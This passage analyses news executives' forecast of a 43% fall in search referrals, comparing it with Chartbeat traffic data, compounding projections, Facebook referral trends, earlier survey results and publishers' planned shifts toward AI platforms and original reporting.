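Futurism reported that the executives expected traffic to their websites to fall by 43%. This greatly exaggerates the expected loss, because the question was only about traffic from search engines. Newman made a similar slip on the podcast when he said, in an answer about search, that publishers expected to lose about 40% of "their traffic".

Google search supplied 7.3% of referrals to the sites in the Chartbeat panel in November 2025. If that traffic fell by 43%, the sites would lose about 3% of their referrals. Search and Discover together supplied 20.3%, so a 43% fall in both would remove about 9%. A publisher that gets a third of its traffic from search would lose about 14% of its total traffic if search fell by 43%.

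Although the executives expected to lose much of their search traffic, 53% were confident about their own company's prospects for the coming year. According to the Reuters Institute, publishers with many subscribers and strong direct traffic could see a path to long-term profitability. Publishers that depend on advertising were more worried.

### How the 43% builds on the one-third fall

Newman puts the expectation and the Chartbeat measurement in neighbouring paragraphs but doesn't derive either from the other. Nothing indicates that participants saw the Chartbeat figures before they answered. Anyone who answered in November can't have seen the full figures, because the month wasn't over.

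The 43% expectation isn't entirely independent of the one-third fall. Executives see their own traffic reports, and someone whose site had just lost a third of its search visits would probably predict a larger fall than someone whose traffic was steady.

The question asked about the next three years, so the expected loss starts from the level of late 2025, when the one-third fall had already happened. If search referrals were 100 in November 2024, they were 67 a year later. Losing 43% of those 67 leaves:

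0.67 × 0.57 ≈ 0.38

If the expected 43% fall followed the 33% fall, referrals in late 2028 would be about 62% below November 2024. The 43% applies only to the referrals left after the first fall, so adding the percentages to get 76% overstates the loss. The wording of the question doesn't suggest that the 43% includes the 33%. If the 43% did include it, publishers would have been expecting to lose only about another 15% (1 − 0.57 ÷ 0.67).

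November 2024 was a high starting point, which makes the 62% fall look larger, as it does the 33% fall. Measured from May 2023, the combined fall is 55% (0.79 × 0.57 ≈ 0.45). Both calculations also combine a count dominated by big sites with an average that weights every executive equally, and they assume the executives were thinking of Google search without Discover. They show how the two percentages fit together, but nobody forecast either result.

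A 43% loss over three years works out at about 17% a year, because 0.83 × 0.83 × 0.83 is about 0.57. That is half the pace that Chartbeat had just recorded. If search referrals instead kept falling by 33% a year, they would be 70% lower after three years:

1 − 0.67³ ≈ 0.70

The table shows several projections for referrals, each assuming the same percentage fall every year. Referrals in November 2024 are set at 100, so every projection starts from 67 in November 2025.

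| Loss over three years | Loss per year | November 2026 | November 2027 | November 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7% | 62 | 58 | 54 |
| 43% (the average answer) | 17% | 56 | 46 | 38 |
| 70% (the latest pace continues) | 33% | 45 | 30 | 20 |
| 75% | 37% | 42 | 27 | 17 |

The people Newman calls pessimists look less extreme when compared with the previous year's fall. Someone who expected to lose 75% over three years was predicting annual falls only slightly worse than that one, while the average executive expected the decline to slow markedly.

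Whether that was optimistic again depends on the starting month. Between May 2023 and November 2025, search referrals fell by about 9% a year, just over half the expected 17%. An executive who regarded the 2024 traffic as a temporary high could reasonably have expected the decline to slow once it was gone. Reeves projects a steeper fall than the average answer, with search traffic to eight British publishing groups halving by the third quarter of 2027.

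Survey respondents estimated only how far traffic would fall by the end of the period, not how quickly. Some may have expected Google to finish its changes within a year and traffic to settle after that, while others may have expected the largest falls at the end. So a large fall in the first year doesn't by itself prove that the 43% estimate was too low.

### Checking the forecast against the fall to July 2026

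The 40% fall between July 2025 and July 2026 that Abu-Fadel reported does not show that publishers had almost reached the expected 43% loss with more than two years to go, because the first four months of that period came before the survey opened. The executives already knew about any visits they had lost by then, and their predictions started from what remained.

If search referrals dropped 20% between July and November 2025, the fall from November to the following July would be 25% (1 − 0.60 ÷ 0.80). If they dropped only 10% by November, the later fall would be 33%. Season matters too, since people search for different things in July and November.

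Even so, referrals were probably falling faster than respondents expected on average. At 17% a year, they would have fallen by about 12% in the eight months from November to July. If they fell only that much, a 40% fall over the full year would require a drop of nearly a third between July and November 2025. Referrals did fall quickly that autumn, so this isn't impossible, but most of the year's loss would have had to come in its first four months. A monthly Chartbeat series for the same sites would settle the question.

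### Facebook's separate 43%

The report also cites Chartbeat data showing that referrals from Facebook were 43% lower in November 2025 than in May 2023. That fall was measured over two and a half years, while the 43% for search is an expectation for the next three. The two figures could easily be confused because Newman mentions the Facebook fall just after the search forecast in the report's summary and describes it as covering the last three years.

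According to Tobitt, Facebook referrals rose 9% in the year to November 2025, while search referrals fell by a third.

The previous edition of the report had a much larger figure for Facebook, a fall of 67% over two years, based on almost 2,000 sites. Most of the difference probably comes from the starting point. If Facebook referrals in May 2023 are set at 100, they were at 57 in November 2025 and about 52 a year earlier, before the 9% rise. For 52 to be a third of the level in late 2022, that level must have been about 158. Facebook had therefore already cut its referrals by more than a third before May 2023, and a comparison that starts then misses the loss. (The sites weren't the same in the two editions, so this is rough.)

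The fall in traffic from Facebook may still have influenced the answers about search. Many of these executives had watched this large source of readers shrink by two-thirds in two years after the company changed its priorities, and Newman mentions the fall when he introduces the search expectation. But if they had expected an equally large fall from Google, the average answer would have been well above 43%.

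### The survey a year earlier

The 2025 edition's survey ran from 20 November to 20 December 2024, starting in the month from which the one-third fall is measured. Of its 326 participants, 74% were worried that search engine referrals might decline in the coming year. According to the Reuters Institute, Chartbeat data showed that total Google search traffic to almost 2,000 news sites was still stable, though a few publishers had reported losses. Referrals from Discover had grown by 12% in a year.

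The executives who worried about search traffic turned out to be right, which is a reason to take executives' expectations seriously. They knew that Google was putting summaries above its links, and they could see what that could do to traffic before the fall showed up in the combined data.

But worry is much easier to get right than a number, because people who expected to lose 5% of their search traffic and people who expected to lose half could both say they were worried. The 74% and the 43% come from different questions, so they don't show whether executives became more pessimistic during 2025.

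Many publishers in the same group also expected Donald Trump's second presidency to bring them more traffic. Instead, referrals from all sources to American sites in the Chartbeat panel fell 28% between November 2024 and November 2025. The election had raised the 2024 figure, but even allowing for that, it's hard to find a boost.

Publishers' expectations about money from AI companies also changed quickly. In the 2025 edition, 36% of commercial publishers expected licensing deals with technology companies to become a significant source of income. A year later, 20% of publishers expected substantial income from AI deals, and another 20% expected none. The questions and the groups weren't identical, but a change of that size within a year is a reason for caution about a forecast that runs to 2028.

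### How earlier predictions turned out

Newman has sometimes reviewed old forecasts. In *Journalism, Media and Technology Predictions 2016*, Newman (2016) counted the previous year's predictions about ad-blocking, messaging apps and a series of cyberattacks as successes. An estimate that Apple would sell about 20 million watches in their first year looked too high, and social media did not play the significant part in the 2015 British election that Newman had predicted.

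These were Newman's own predictions, not survey averages, and the successful ones mostly got the direction of change right. The watch forecast gave a number, which was wrong. The 2016 edition also got the timing wrong when it predicted that Samsung would release a phone that year that folded like a book. Samsung didn't sell one until 2019. A three-year error would ruin a three-year forecast of search traffic even if the general idea was sound.

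Nobody seems to have published a comparison of the survey's numerical expectations with what later happened to traffic. The 43% figure can't be fully tested until late 2028, so the reliability of an average like this is unknown.

*Everyone’s bracing for the search apocalypse. But are we all feeling fine?* (2026), published in August by the Lenfest Institute, an American non-profit that supports local journalism, reports that about two-thirds of newspaper executives polled expected search referrals to fall by 25% or more in the next 12 months. The rest expected them to hold steady. A loss of 25% a year would come to 58% over three years, so most of these executives were gloomier than the average in Newman's survey. However, they were a different group and had seen another eight months of decline.

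David Grant, who wrote up the poll, thinks the respondents may be too pessimistic, because local newspapers mostly publish the kinds of articles that have kept their search traffic, and because many have already had the worst of the drop. The point about subject matter fits the evidence on AI Overviews, but it is less clear that the worst is over, since Chartbeat's latest figures show the decline getting steeper. Grant also cites the Local Media Consortium, an association of local publishers, which puts its members' actual losses at 25% to 50%.

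### What publishers planned to do

Newman also asked the executives where they would put more or less effort in 2026. The report gives the results as net scores, which are the percentage who chose "more" minus the percentage who chose "less". For example, if 70% plan more effort and 9% plan less, the net score is +61.

AI platforms such as ChatGPT and Gemini had exactly that score. Traditional search engine optimisation for Google scored −25. A net score is based on how many people plan to do more or less, not on how big a change each one plans, so the −25 doesn't mean that publishers planned to cut their work on search by a quarter.

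The score of −25 also does not show that most respondents planned a cut, although Tobitt reads it that way. It could result from 35% planning less effort, 10% planning more and 55% planning no change. A score of +61 does show a majority, because at least 61% of respondents must have chosen "more" to produce it.

Some of the scores can be set beside those in the 2025 edition.

| Platform | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
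|---|---|---|
| YouTube | +52 | +74 |
| AI platforms | +56 | +61 |
| TikTok | +48 | +56 |
| Instagram | +43 | +41 |
| Google Discover | +27 | +19 |
| X | −68 | −52 |

Publishers were already enthusiastic about AI platforms a year earlier, before the one-third fall, so the fall can't be the main reason. Traffic can't be the reason either, because ChatGPT supplies only 0.02% of referrals. Publishers may be hoping for licensing income or trying to get a place in AI answers before their competitors do. Three-quarters also expected agentic tools, AI systems that find information for people without waiting for each question, to have a large or very large impact on the news industry.

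Discover's score fell but stayed positive, so publishers still planned to put more effort into Discover and less into another Google product. That makes sense for a site that gets more visits from Discover, but it leaves the site just as dependent on Google.

In a separate question, 264 people chose which kinds of journalism would become more or less important for competing in the age of AI. Original investigations and on-the-ground reporting scored +91, analysis +82 and human stories +72. Service journalism, which includes practical guides and advice, scored −42. General news scored −38, and evergreen articles, which stay useful for years, scored −32.

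These choices fit the evidence on which articles lose clicks to AI summaries. Martin Schori, head of AI at the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet, told Newman that newspapers should probably concentrate on work that is hard to summarize in a few bullet points. Newman presents the plans as a response to the expected loss of search traffic. That is plausible, but the report doesn't test it by comparing the plans of people who expected large losses with those of people who expected small ones.

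The plans could also help to bring the forecast about. Guides and evergreen articles have long attracted readers from search, so a publisher that stops producing them will get fewer search visits whatever Google does. If guides bring in 30% of a site's search visits, spread evenly among them, and the editor drops half of the guides, search referrals fall by 15% even if Google's results page stays the same.
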